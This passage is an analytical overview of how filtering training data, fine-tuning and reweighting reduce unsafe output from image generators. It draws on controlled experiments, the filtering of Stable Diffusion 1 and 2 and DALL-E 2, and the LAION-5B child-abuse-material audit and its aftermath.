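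### When the target equals retraining

Suppose the pre-trained model matches its data perfectly, so that its distribution, in the notation of the previous section, is (1 − s) · W + s · U, where W is the wanted part and U is the unwanted part. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) describes the two extremes of a tilt. A very weak tilt returns the pre-trained distribution, and a very strong one concentrates on the best-scoring images the model can generate. If all wanted images have zero energy, they tie for the best score, so with zero tolerance the target is the original distribution restricted to wanted images, which is W. In the worked example, the three benign kinds would make up 55.6%, 27.8% and 16.7% of W.

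Perfect retraining on perfectly filtered data also gives W, the target of constrained fine-tuning. This holds for each prompt separately, because deleting the unwanted images does not change the relative frequencies of the remaining images with the same caption.

The equivalence also holds when fine-tuning is weak and filtering is imperfect. Suppose a filter misses one in 11 unwanted images at random. For each caption, the remaining data has the same proportions of wanted and unwanted images as an energy tilt with β = ln 11 would produce, so a perfect model trained on that data would also generate 1% unwanted images for the first prompt and 45% for the second.

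The two targets also match inside the denoiser. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that a tilt multiplies the pre-trained probability of a noisy image y by the average of exp(−βE) over the clean images that y could have come from. With energies of 0 and 1, this factor is 1 − r + r · exp(−β), where r is the probability that y came from an unwanted image. With zero tolerance, the factor is 1 − r, and adding the gradient of its logarithm to the pre-trained score gives exactly the score of W.

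The same correction applied to the estimate of the clean image is

m_W(y) = m(y) + r/(1 − r) · (m(y) − m_U(y))

where m, m_W and m_U are the average clean images according to all the data, the wanted part and the unwanted part. In the earlier one-pixel dataset, 90% of the images were white (+1) and 10% black (−1), and the best estimate at y = 0 was 0.8. If black is unwanted, the correction gives 0.8 + (0.1/0.9) × (0.8 + 1) = 1, which is pure white.

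Some developers apply this correction during generation, without changing the model's weights. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) adapts one such method, the safe denoiser, from images to text, and assumes that safe data far outnumber unsafe data. Computing the correction exactly is impractical because the weight r/(1 − r) requires a calculation over all the safe data, which is most of the training set, at every step of generation (*The Tokens Strike Back*, 2026). Constrained fine-tuning tries to build an approximation of the correction into the model's weights. George and colleagues do this with a small adapter, and they do not claim that even a training loss of zero would guarantee the target distribution.

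### Why they differ in practice

If all of a prompt's output was unwanted, strict removal leaves nothing to renormalise, and the formula divides zero by zero. With any finite β, if all the images have the same energy, the factor exp(−β) cancels and the model keeps generating what it did before. If 99.9% of the output was unwanted, strict removal multiplies the probability of the remaining 0.1% by a thousand. The remaining images may mostly be failed ones, since pre-training did little to correct errors in such rare outputs.

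Perfect filtering leaves the same gap, because no images with that caption remain in the dataset. A retrained network still produces a picture, which depends on how the network generalizes to a prompt it wasn't trained on. If the developer reused a text encoder that was trained on the word, the network may treat the prompt like a related one. The theory doesn't imply that a fine-tuned model would produce the same picture.

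Another difference is that filtering acts on training images, whereas a constraint acts on outputs. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its dataset has no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it includes personal photographs, for example from Disney World. When prompted with the character's name, the model produces images that closely resemble him. A constraint that scored outputs for resemblance to Mickey Mouse would penalise these images, whichever training images the model had learned them from.

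It is also difficult to decide what belongs in the forget set. Bogen and colleagues observe that removing copyrighted pictures of Spiderman would leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Removing everything related to comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue might work, but it would also remove many images that nobody objected to. A constraint requires a similar decision, because the classifier has to determine which outputs count as Spiderman, but the developer can at least test the classifier directly on the images that users would see.

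Generalisation widens the gap. The previous section described a model that combines a knife and a frightened person even though the filter removed every image with both. A tilt can suppress that combination in a pre-trained model, while retraining on the filtered data may leave it in place. The fine-tuned model would then be safer than the retain-only model, but would score worse on a test of how closely the two match because it suppresses the combination. Developers therefore need one standard for stopping certain outputs and another for undoing the influence of certain data. Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard" in quotation marks when they apply it to retraining.

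Unwanted images can also teach a model useful things. *Pristine Models* (2026) compares a model trained on all its data with one trained only on the safe part. The first could reproduce the cartoon character SpongeBob. The second did not reproduce him but put gift wrap in the wrong place, apparently because the removed images had contained useful examples. This cannot happen in the idealised theory, where W is the same however the developer arrives at it. But a real network has to estimate W from a limited number of images, and images from outside W can improve the estimate. Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned from those images. To get both benefits, *Pristine Models* trains on everything while steering the restricted knowledge into a branch of the network that the developer can later cut off. It reports better images than safe-only training and far fewer unsafe ones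 than ordinary training on all the data.

A tilt also preserves the pre-trained model's mistakes. If that model draws hands badly, images from the closest permitted distribution will have equally bad hands. A retrained model makes new mistakes, which vary from run to run. Bogen and colleagues note that two models trained on the same dataset may give noticeably different outputs for the same prompt, so even two models trained only on the retained data will not match exactly.

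Two models can produce the same outputs with different weights. For example, swapping two units in a layer of a neural network, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. More importantly, a fine-tuned model can behave like one trained only on the retained images but still hold information about the unwanted ones. This is obvious with a separate low-rank adapter, because deleting the adapter restores the original model. Bogen and colleagues point out that researchers usually judge unlearning by prompting the model and inspecting its outputs, which cannot establish what the weights contain. They think suppressing outputs would probably not satisfy a law that explicitly required a developer to remove particular training data.

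### Constraints that keep a model close to chosen distributions

A developer can also constrain a model by what it must resemble. Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro (2024), in *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training*, minimise D(q‖p), where q is the original distribution, subject to upper limits on D(qᵢ‖p) for one or more chosen distributions qᵢ. The chosen distribution might be a class of faces that is too rare in the dataset. With a single chosen distribution q₁ and multiplier λ, the solution is a mixture:

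p = (q + λ · q₁) / (1 + λ)

This solution adds probabilities, whereas an energy tilt multiplies them. When the distributions do not overlap, a limit of b nats gives the chosen distribution a share of exp(−b) of the output. A limit of ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, therefore guarantees a class a fifth of the output. If the developer instead sets the limit on the training loss, a more varied class gets a larger share for the same limit.

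The method also applies to fine-tuning on new data, where one of the distributions is the pre-trained model's output. Khalafi and colleagues report that their constrained model learned the new data without losing much of its original ability, while an unconstrained model tended to overfit.

A mixture can reduce unwanted output if the chosen distribution is W. In the worked example, a limit of 0.01 nats on D(W‖p) gives λ = 9 and the same final shares as the tilt (55%, 27.5%, 16.5% and 1%). On the prompt that was 90% unwanted, mixing with λ = 9 divides the unwanted share itself by ten, leaving 9%, compared with 45% under the tilt. Mixing also works on a prompt whose output was entirely unwanted, where a tilt has no benign images to scale up.

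However, a mixture requires the developer to supply wanted images for every such prompt, and so to decide what the model should show instead. A tilt needs only a classifier that recognises unwanted images. A mixture also cannot remove anything completely, because for any finite λ it includes some of the original distribution.

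## Controlled training runs: changing only the share of unsafe images

Released image generators differ in data, size and design, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of unsafe training images. After measuring 17 such models, Friedrich and colleagues trained their own series, changing only the dataset. As the unsafe share of the training data rose from 0% to 9.6%, unsafe output on a mostly adversarial set of prompts rose from 16.6% to 26.4%. Adding unsafe images therefore increased unsafe output, but the model trained without any still produced it well over half as often as the model trained with the largest share.

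### One model, seven datasets

The team trained PRX-1.2B, a flow-matching model with 1.2 billion parameters, using a frozen T5-Gemma text encoder. Every model trained for 100,000 steps with the same settings and random seed. The paper gives a batch size of 256 images, but *Dose-Response C5*, the team's model card for one of the models, gives 1,024. If the larger figure is right, the models trained on each image four times as often as the calculations below assume, but comparisons between the models would not be affected.

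All 7.94 million images were synthetic. Most came from FLUX, a family of image generators made by Black Forest Labs, and the rest from Midjourney. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which also supplied computing resources. The team has released its models, outputs and labels to researchers who request access.

LlavaGuard labelled 96,000 of the images (1.2%) unsafe. The team trained one model on the original dataset and another on the same dataset without those images. To reach unsafe shares of 5% and 9.6%, they added copies of unsafe images in equal numbers from each of LlavaGuard's nine categories. They also made three smaller datasets. Two were random samples that kept the original share, and the third combined all 96,000 unsafe images with 904,000 safe ones.

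Each model then generated 10,000 images from the same prompts. 1,000 images came from ordinary prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts designed to elicit unsafe images, with 1,000 for each category. The table shows how many images LlavaGuard labelled unsafe.

| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images, including copies | Unsafe output, all prompts | Adversarial prompts | Ordinary prompts |
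|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 23.8% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 26.0% | 1.4% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 29.0% | 1.5% |

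Among the four large datasets, the first 1.2 percentage points of unsafe training images raised the share of unsafe outputs by about 4 points, while the last 4.6 raised it by less than one. Friedrich and colleagues fitted a curve to these results that levels off at about 27% unsafe outputs. The curve has four adjustable parameters, and the seven datasets have only four different unsafe shares, so the close fit is weak evidence for its exact shape or ceiling.

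Three other classifiers, LlamaGuard-3, ShieldGemma and the Stable Diffusion Safety Checker, scored the same outputs. They classified between 9.2% and 19.3% of the filtered model's outputs as unsafe, but all ranked the large datasets in the same order. A model with 3.6 billion parameters produced 16.3% unsafe output when trained on the filtered data and 19.7% when trained on the original data, close to the smaller model's results. Both models use the same architecture, so a different one might behave differently.

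Results varied when the training was repeated with other random seeds. Across five trained models per dataset and five sets of starting noise per model, unsafe output averaged 17.7% for the filtered data and 21.8% for the original. Individual results for the filtered data ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, a range that includes the headline figure of 16.6%. Those for the original data ranged from 20.6% to 22.9%. Treating each trained model as a single observation gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 6.5 percentage points for the reduction in unsafe output from filtering.

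The published table of these repeats appears to contain an error. For both datasets, the row for one trained model is identical to the column for one set of starting noise, which would almost never happen with independent measurements. Leaving out that row and column gives averages of 17.9% and 21.7%, so the main result does not depend on them. A later pair of runs, scored on 4,000 of the prompts, also gave about 16% with no unsafe images in the training data, 20% with a 1.2% share and 25% to 26% with a 9.6% share.

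### Share, count or repetition

A larger unsafe share usually means more unsafe images as well, and the smaller datasets help to separate the two effects. With the share held at 1.2%, cutting the dataset from 7.94 million images to one million reduced the number of unsafe images from 96,000 to 12,100. Unsafe output barely changed, from 20.6% to 21.5%, which is within sampling error. Putting the same 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of one million, where they made up eight times as large a share, raised unsafe output to 26.2%.

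The model trained on 100,000 images does not fit this pattern, since 23.5% of its output was unsafe at the same 1.2% share. Friedrich and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. At 256 images per step, that model would have trained on each image 256 times.

Repetition could also explain the main result. When the number of training steps is fixed, a larger unsafe share means the model is trained on unsafe images more often. With the original data, this happened about 310,000 times, or roughly three times per unsafe file. With 9.6% unsafe data, it happened about 2.5 million times, or 26 times per original unsafe file.

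To test this, the team trained a model for 200,000 steps on data in which 0.6% of images were unsafe. By the end, it had seen unsafe images about 310,000 times, as often as the 1.2% model had after 100,000 steps. Its unsafe output rate was 18.8%, compared with 20.0% for the 1.2% model on the same 4,000 prompts. That gap is only slightly larger than its sampling error of about 0.9 points. The stronger evidence is that the 0.6% model's rate hardly changed as its exposure to unsafe images doubled. The rate was 18.4% at step 100,000 and between 18.0% and 18.9% at every later checkpoint.

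This makes repetition an unlikely explanation at low shares, although the evidence comes from one training run. The team did not vary the amount of training at the 9.6% share, where the unsafe images appear far more often. Friedrich and colleagues originally described filtering as "scale-invariant" above about a million images. In the revised paper, they claim only that removing a fixed fraction worked equally well at one million and eight million images for the same amount of training. Web datasets such as LAION-5B are hundreds of times larger.

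### Ordinary prompts and kinds of content

On ordinary prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe output, with no clear trend as the unsafe share rose. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the effect appears only on adversarial prompts, but 1,000 prompts are too few to rule out a small effect on ordinary ones. Nine unsafe images in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate between 0.4% and 1.7%. In the earlier Bayes calculation, a prompt that is one-tenth as likely among unsafe images as among safe ones gives 0.12% unsafe output when 1.2% of the training images are unsafe, and about 1% when 9.6% are. Classifier errors could easily hide an increase of that size.

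The paper reports that filtering removed about 35% of the risk from adversarial prompts. That figure compares the filtered model with one trained on 5% unsafe data, a share the team reached by adding copies of unsafe images. Compared with training on the original dataset, filtering reduced unsafe output from 22.8% to 18.3%, a drop of about a fifth.

The most common kinds of unsafe training images did not have the largest effect on the outputs. The last three columns of this table show each category as a percentage of all generated images.

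| Category | Portion of the original unsafe images | Output at 0% unsafe share | Output at 1.2% | Output at 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons or substance abuse | 37.5% | 2.92% | 3.72% | 3.68% |
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.07% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | 5.47% | 7.11% |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39% | 3.20% | 3.88% |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.57% | 0.45% | 1.21% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.18% | 0.60% |

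Compared with the original dataset, filtering cut nudity by 40% and sexual content by 25%, but violence by only 9%. Hate and self-harm were slightly more common after filtering, though the numbers are too small to mean much. The pattern fits the earlier prediction that filtering works less well against scenes made up of harmless parts, as violent scenes often are. Developers with a limited budget should therefore choose which categories to filter by how much filtering them changes the outputs, instead of by how many files they contain.

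The results at 9.6% are harder to interpret because the added copies also changed the mix of categories. The original dataset had only about 190 self-harm images, so each would have needed roughly 400 extra copies for self-harm to make up an equal ninth of the added images. But the one-million-image dataset reached the same 9.6% with the original mix and no added copies, and its total unsafe output was almost the same. The copying may have affected individual categories, but it probably does not explain the overall rise.

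### The 17-fold amplification claim

When 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, 20.6% of the model's outputs were unsafe on a set of prompts that was 90% adversarial. Friedrich and colleagues describe this as a 17-fold amplification, but the ratio depends on the mix of prompts. On ordinary prompts, 0.9% of outputs were unsafe, which is less than the training share.

The calculation also attributes all unsafe output to unsafe training images, but the filtered model produced 16.6% unsafe output after training on none. By the same method, its amplification would be infinite. Training on the original data raised unsafe output by about 4 percentage points, a little over three times that data's unsafe share. Even this smaller ratio applies only to this set of prompts.

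The choice of classifier also matters. The team ran all four classifiers on both the training images and the outputs, so readers can calculate the ratio for each one.

| Classifier | Unsafe share of original training data | Unsafe output, original data | Ratio | Unsafe output after LlavaGuard filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.21% | 20.6% | 17.0 | 16.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 1.72% | 22.9% | 13.3 | 19.3% |
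| Stable Diffusion Safety Checker | 2.43% | 12.0% | 4.9 | 9.2% |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 12.76% | 11.0% | 0.9 | 9.2% |

As measured with LlamaGuard-3, the model produced unsafe images slightly less often than they occurred in its training data. Filtering lowered unsafe output by 1.8 to 4 points across all four classifiers, but their results do not support a general amplification factor. None of the classifiers' policies is a legal standard, and Friedrich and colleagues caution against treating the rates as evidence that a model produces illegal images.

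### Why unsafe output remains at zero

In the first version of the paper, Friedrich and colleagues attributed the floor to the frozen text encoder, which had learned unsafe associations from its own training data. They dropped that explanation after running more controls. For every model in the table below, at least one classifier was used to filter the training data, and all the images it flagged as unsafe were removed.

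| Images removed before training | Training images | Text encoder | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by LlavaGuard | 7.85 million | T5-Gemma | 16.6% |
| Flagged by any of the four classifiers | 6.69 million | T5-Gemma | 13.6% |
| Flagged by any of the four, smaller sample | 769,000 | T5-Gemma | 13.8% |
| Flagged by LlavaGuard, smaller sample | 769,000 | T5-Gemma | 15.3% |
| Flagged by LlavaGuard, real photographs | 1.49 million | T5-Gemma | 23.1% |
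| Flagged by LlavaGuard | 7.85 million | CLIP | 14.7% |
| Flagged by LlavaGuard | 7.85 million | SafeCLIP | 9.6% |

LlavaGuard may have missed some unsafe images, which could explain the floor. Among the images it passed, 1.0% were flagged by at least two of the other three classifiers. Friedrich and colleagues call this far too little to account for the floor. But their argument has the same problem as the 17-fold figure, since adversarial prompts can draw out rare content, as the Bayes calculation showed.

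Retraining provides better evidence. When the team retrained the model without any image flagged by at least one of the four classifiers (14.7% of the filtered dataset), the share of unsafe outputs fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%. Even this drop is uncertain, because changing the random seed moved the filtered model's results by several points. Unsafe images that all four classifiers missed could still contribute. However, LlavaGuard, one of the four, also judged the outputs, so the model produced images that LlavaGuard flags after training only on images it had passed. Missed images therefore don't explain clearly unsafe outputs well, though borderline training images could lead to outputs just unsafe enough to be flagged.

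Models trained on filtered photographs can also produce unsafe images, so the problem is not limited to synthetic training data. The team filtered 1.5 million photographs from web collections with LlavaGuard and trained a new model on what remained. Its output was 23.1% unsafe, higher than in any of the 25 repeat measurements with filtered synthetic data. The experiment does not show how much filtering helps with photographs, because the team did not train a model on the unfiltered set for comparison. The rate may be higher partly because classifiers recognise realistic unsafe scenes more easily. Friedrich and colleagues suggest a similar reason for a rise they found after fine-tuning on safe, attractive images.

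The text encoder affects the floor. SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe associations, reduced unsafe output by about a third, from 14.7% with ordinary CLIP to 9.6%. The paper reports a 42% reduction because it compares SafeCLIP with T5-Gemma, but the fairer comparison is with ordinary CLIP, which has the same design. Filtering reduced unsafe output by a similar amount with all three encoders, 3.4 to 4.1 percentage points, so a developer can combine filtering with a safer encoder.

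A safer encoder may work by giving the denoiser a milder version of the prompt. The denoiser might still draw the unsafe image if it received the original meaning another way. The SafeCLIP result is therefore good evidence that the encoder influences the output, but weak evidence that the ability to draw unsafe images comes from the encoder.

The team also looked for a single "unsafe direction" in T5-Gemma's output. They averaged the encodings of 400 unsafe prompts and 400 safe ones, took the difference, and removed that direction from the encoder's output during generation. Unsafe output was 15.6% before the change, 16.8% after it, and 15.4% when they removed a random direction instead. This rules out one simple mechanism, but the encoder could still represent unsafe meaning in a more complicated way.

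*Pristine Models* offers separate evidence that a text encoder's knowledge of an object is not enough for a model to generate it. In one experiment, the researchers trained a denoiser from scratch on 131 ImageNet classes, nearly all of them dogs and their wild relatives, using a frozen CLIP text encoder that had already learned about many other things. When they asked for one of the 869 missing classes, such as a garbage truck, a classifier recognised the requested object in 2% of the images, compared with 67% for a model trained on all the classes. When prompts described the object without naming it, the figures were 2.8% and 32.3%.

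The text encoder could represent a garbage truck, but the denoiser had not learned to generate one. By contrast, Friedrich and colleagues' filtered model trained on millions of varied images and may have learned most of the parts of an unsafe scene from harmless pictures. They favour this explanation, which fits the small effect of filtering on violence. But they reach it mainly by eliminating alternatives and have not traced particular unsafe outputs to harmless training images.

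Controlled experiments with simple shapes support the idea that models combine familiar elements more easily than they produce new ones. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, models trained on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels drew them reliably up to a radius of 24 but failed at 27 and above. Increasing the dataset from 10,000 to 80,000 images did not help. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) describes models that can combine some complicated concepts but fail unpredictably with others that seem just as hard. A developer therefore cannot easily tell which harmless images would have to be removed.

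A category missing from the training data may also be close to what the model has learned from the rest. *Opt-In Art* (2024) trained a model only on photographs and then taught it an artist's style from a few examples. In user studies, the results were on a par with those of models trained on large amounts of art. The model had evidently learned most of what it needed from the photographs.

Classifier errors may account for part of the floor. After 25,000 training steps, LlavaGuard labelled 33.5% of the filtered model's output unsafe, about the same as for the original data. By step 100,000 the filtered model's rate had halved, although its training data had not changed. Half-trained models produce malformed pictures, and Friedrich and colleagues found in another experiment that visual artefacts can trigger the classifier. Such errors cannot be common on all subjects, because only about 1%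 of the fully trained models' output on ordinary prompts was labelled unsafe. They could be more common for adversarial prompts, where a distorted body might look injured. Human ratings of the flagged images would help show how much of the floor is real.

The floor comes mostly from prompts that produce unsafe images only some of the time. The filtered model generated 16 images for each of 256 prompts. For 57% of the prompts, none of the images was unsafe. Another 40% gave a mixture, and 2% gave only unsafe images. Someone who generated 16 images per prompt would therefore get at least one unsafe image from about 43% of these prompts, even though fewer than one in six images was unsafe overall.

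### What filtering costs

Removing the 96,000 unsafe images had no clear effect on image quality. FID (lower is better) was 28.1 with filtering and 27.9 without. CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, was 0.261 with filtering and 0.260 without. The ImageReward score, which comes from a model of human preferences, was −1.226 with filtering and −1.191 without. The filtered model had the lowest ImageReward score of the seven models, but the differences were small.

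This is a mild test because the filter removed only 1.2% of the data. *Pristine Models* also compares two models trained on CC12M, a collection of captioned web images, one with and one without the roughly 38% of images that a classifier had marked as restricted. The restricted categories included weapons and copyrighted characters, as well as five harmless concepts that the researchers chose for the test. Removing the marked images cut the rate at which the model produced a restricted concept on request from 56.4% to 5.9%. But scores on prompts that did not ask for restricted content also fell, from 84.2 to 79.3 on DPG-Bench, which tests how well images follow detailed prompts, and from 5.59 to 4.79 on PRISM-Bench, a similar test.

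The model trained only on safe data also had fewer images to learn from, which could explain some of the loss. An ImageNet test in *Pristine Models* suggests that missing content matters too. The researchers prompted the models for images of dogs made of materials such as bronze and algae, which were common in the removed classes but rare in the remaining ones. On a measure of how closely the object and material matched a reference image, the model trained on everything scored 0.77 and the safe-only model scored 0.69.

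Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, also trained models from scratch and found that filtering gave limited protection and made related harmless concepts harder to generate.

Filtering takes computing time as well. Friedrich and colleagues used about 370 GPU-hours to label the 7.94 million images with LlavaGuard, roughly three times as many as training one model took. Running the other three classifiers on the same images and all four on the photographs took about 1,500 more, on newer processors. A developer can reuse the labels for later models but must run the classifier again to apply a different definition of "unsafe".

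## Released models: what filtering and retraining cost and achieved

In 2022 Stability AI trained the second version of Stable Diffusion from scratch on data filtered to remove explicit images. On one set of prompts, it produced about half as many pictures with exposed body parts as version 1.4. Training took around 200,000 GPU-hours, and many people kept using the first version. These results are harder to interpret than those from the controlled runs because the developers changed several things at once, but they come from models that people actually used.

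### Stable Diffusion 1 and 2

The developers began training Stable Diffusion version 1 on the English-language part of LAION-5B and later used narrower subsets. CompVis, the research group behind latent diffusion, lists these subsets in its *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. The developers selected them for high resolution, visual appeal and a low probability of a watermark, but not for safety. The card warns that LAION-5B contains adult material and is unfit for use in products without additional safeguards. It also reports that the model memorised some duplicated images because nobody had removed the extra copies.

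The developers could have filtered out explicit images at that stage, since Schuhmann and colleagues had published the dataset with safety tags from a classifier so that users could extract a safer subset. Instead, version 1 came with a separate program that checked each finished picture and censored those it classified as explicit. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues point out in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) that users could easily disable this check because the code and the model's weights were public.

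For version 2, the developers filtered the training data itself. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* describes 550,000 training steps on images of 256 × 256 pixels and 850,000 more at 512 × 512. LAION's classifier gives each image a probability of being unsafe, and the developers set the cut-off at 0.1, which they call conservative. They therefore excluded even an image with a 15% probability of being unsafe.

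Fortune (2022) reports that Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, explained the change by telling users that the company had to choose between stopping people from generating images of children and stopping them from generating pornography. A model that has learned both can combine them, even if no training image does. Removing one of them from the dataset is a more reliable defence than searching for images that contain both.

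Some users protested at the loss of nude images. According to The Decoder, Mostaque replied that they could fine-tune the model on explicit content themselves. The filter therefore changed what the released model could do, but did not prevent users from adding the content back.

Users also noticed that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" to a prompt no longer had the same effect, and some suspected that Stability AI had removed the illustrator's work from the dataset. According to Fortune, Mostaque said the company had not filtered out artists and that the change came from how the model encodes prompts. Version 1 used OpenAI's CLIP as its text encoder, while version 2 used LAION's OpenCLIP. Changing the encoder can make an artist's name less effective without removing any of the artist's pictures from the dataset. The denoiser may still be able to produce the style if a user describes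 it in other words.

### How much explicit output remained

Gandikota and colleagues tested both versions by generating one image for each of 4,703 prompts from Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a public benchmark. They counted the images in which an automatic detector found exposed body parts. They also tested their own fine-tuning method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which trains a model to steer away from a named concept.

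| Model | Images with exposed body parts | Share of all images | Change from version 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 796 | 16.9% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, retrained on filtered data | 417 | 8.9% | −48% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 after ESD fine-tuning | 134 | 2.8% | −83% |

The drop from 796 to 417 may not be due to filtering alone, because version 2 also had a different text encoder and training schedule. When Friedrich and colleagues changed only the data, filtering reduced nudity by 40%. The two reductions are similar in size, but the models, prompts and classifiers were so different that this may be a coincidence.

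Part of the remaining output may be due to a mismatch between the filter and the test. Stability AI filtered for explicit pornographic material, whereas the detector counted various exposed body parts, which can also appear in images that aren't pornographic. Gandikota and colleagues also found that the detector often reported male genitalia where there were none. When they checked that category by hand, they found that ESD had eliminated it, while version 2.0 had reduced it by 60%.

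Fine-tuning did better than retraining on this test, but it had an easier task. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD to erase "nudity", which is almost exactly what the detector measured, and they tested ordinary benchmark prompts rather than prompts designed to recover the erased concept. The result shows that a brief fine-tuning run can suppress a category more strongly than a large filtered training run, but it does not show that the fine-tuned model could no longer generate that category.

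Gandikota and colleagues note that users blamed version 2's lower image quality on the removal of explicit images and other subjects, and that the cost of training such a model makes the causes hard to establish. To test the complaint properly, Stability AI would have had to train a second large model on unfiltered data with everything else unchanged. Friedrich and colleagues later made this comparison with far shorter training runs and found no clear effect on quality from filtering out 1.2% of the images.

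### Filters that also removed people

Stability AI confirmed in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had drastically reduced the number of people in the dataset, so users had to work harder to get good pictures of them. The company also reported better pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes. The strict cut-off had evidently excluded many harmless photographs of people along with the explicit ones.

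Stability AI loosened the filter within weeks, raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.98, according to its *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*. The new setting kept even images that the classifier scored as 95% likely to be unsafe. Stability AI said the looser filter still removed adult content with fewer false positives, and reported better anatomy and hands. It did not publish an error rate for either setting, so it is unclear how much explicit material the change let back in.

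Stability AI made this correction by fine-tuning the existing model for another 220,000 steps, about 16% of the number it had used to train version 2. Adding images back took much less training than removing them had, because the developers could continue from the filtered model. They had trained that model from random weights so that it would not learn the explicit images.

OpenAI had described a similar side effect earlier in 2022, in a post called *DALL·E 2 Pre-Training Mitigations*. It had filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2, and the filters removed images of women more often than images of men. The model trained on the filtered data was more likely to show men when a prompt did not specify a gender. OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualised settings more often, and that the classifiers used for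 filtering may have been biased.

OpenAI kept the filter but gave more weight in training to the kinds of images that filtering had made rarer. To set the weights, it trained another classifier to distinguish the filtered dataset from the unfiltered one. For example, suppose a filter removes 20% of the photographs of women and 5% of those of men. Multiplying the loss by 1/0.80 = 1.25 for the remaining photographs of women and by 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 for those of men restores the original balance.

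Unlike a looser cut-off, reweighting does not readmit any explicit images. But it cannot restore a kind of image that the filter has removed completely, and it corrects only imbalances that the second classifier can detect. In theory, the filter used before retraining removes only unwanted images and leaves the proportions of the rest unchanged. Both companies found that real filters do not do this, so they needed a second correction after filtering.

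### The audit of LAION-5B

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online technology, published an audit of the dataset behind Stable Diffusion. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* examined the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The count depends on the standard of proof. The Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* refers to hundreds of known images, while TRT World gives over 3,200 suspected images, of which outside organisations had validated roughly 1,000.

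LAION withdrew its datasets shortly before the audit was released. It said it had built filters to detect and remove illegal content before publishing the datasets, but 404 Media found public chat messages showing that LAION's leaders knew such content could still end up in them.

LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, about eight months after the withdrawal. It came in two editions, one labelled "research-safe" (LAION, 2024). Child-protection organisations, including the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, supplied lists of links and image hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, so LAION could search for known images without looking at them. 404 Media reports that LAION removed 2,236 links by matching against these lists.

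The 2,236 links were about one in every 2.5 million entries. Matching against lists finds only images that an organisation has already identified, so LAION described the new dataset as cleaned of *known* links to suspected material. A classifier could find unlisted images, but it would also produce false positives, like those that removed images of people from Stable Diffusion 2's training data.

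It is uncertain how much so few images affected what the models could do. The Stanford researchers thought the images probably did influence the models, and noted that some victims appeared repeatedly. According to TRT World, anti-abuse researchers had previously believed that models produced abusive images only by combining adult pornography with harmless photographs of children. The audit revealed another possible source but did not rule out that one. The known files had to be removed in any case because they record the abuse of real children, but removing them does not stop a model from combining the other two kinds of image.

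### Why a withdrawal cannot reach existing copies

LAION-5B consists of links and captions, not images, so people who trained models on it first had to download the images. By the time of the audit, copies of the link table, copies of the images, and models trained on those images were outside LAION's control. Taking the table offline therefore affected only future downloads.

Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had the illegal material unless they had taken extraordinary measures to prevent it. LAION asked users to stop using the dataset and delete their copies, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*. Thiel's group similarly asked people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or work with intermediaries to clean them (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

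Deleting the images would not change a model that had already trained on them. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), the Stanford report also recommended that distributors withdraw generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible. Thiel was most concerned about versions without safeguards that people often used to make abusive images. He named Civitai, a popular site for sharing models, as one platform that could stop offering them.

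Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still one of the five most downloaded Stable Diffusion models on the hosting site Hugging Face in June 2024, six months after the audit. Runway, a company that had worked with Stability AI, had removed it by early September. Anyone who already had the file could still run it, share it or build on it. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had said in TRT World that an older version could not be taken back either.

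The same limit applies to a fine-tuned replacement. A developer who has published a model's weights can't make users switch to a new version, whereas one who runs the model on its own servers can move every user at once by swapping the weights. Stable Diffusion 2 had mixed success in getting people to switch. The five most downloaded models in June 2024 included versions 1.4 and 1.5 and three later models, but not version 2.0 or 2.1.

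### Whether newer models are safer

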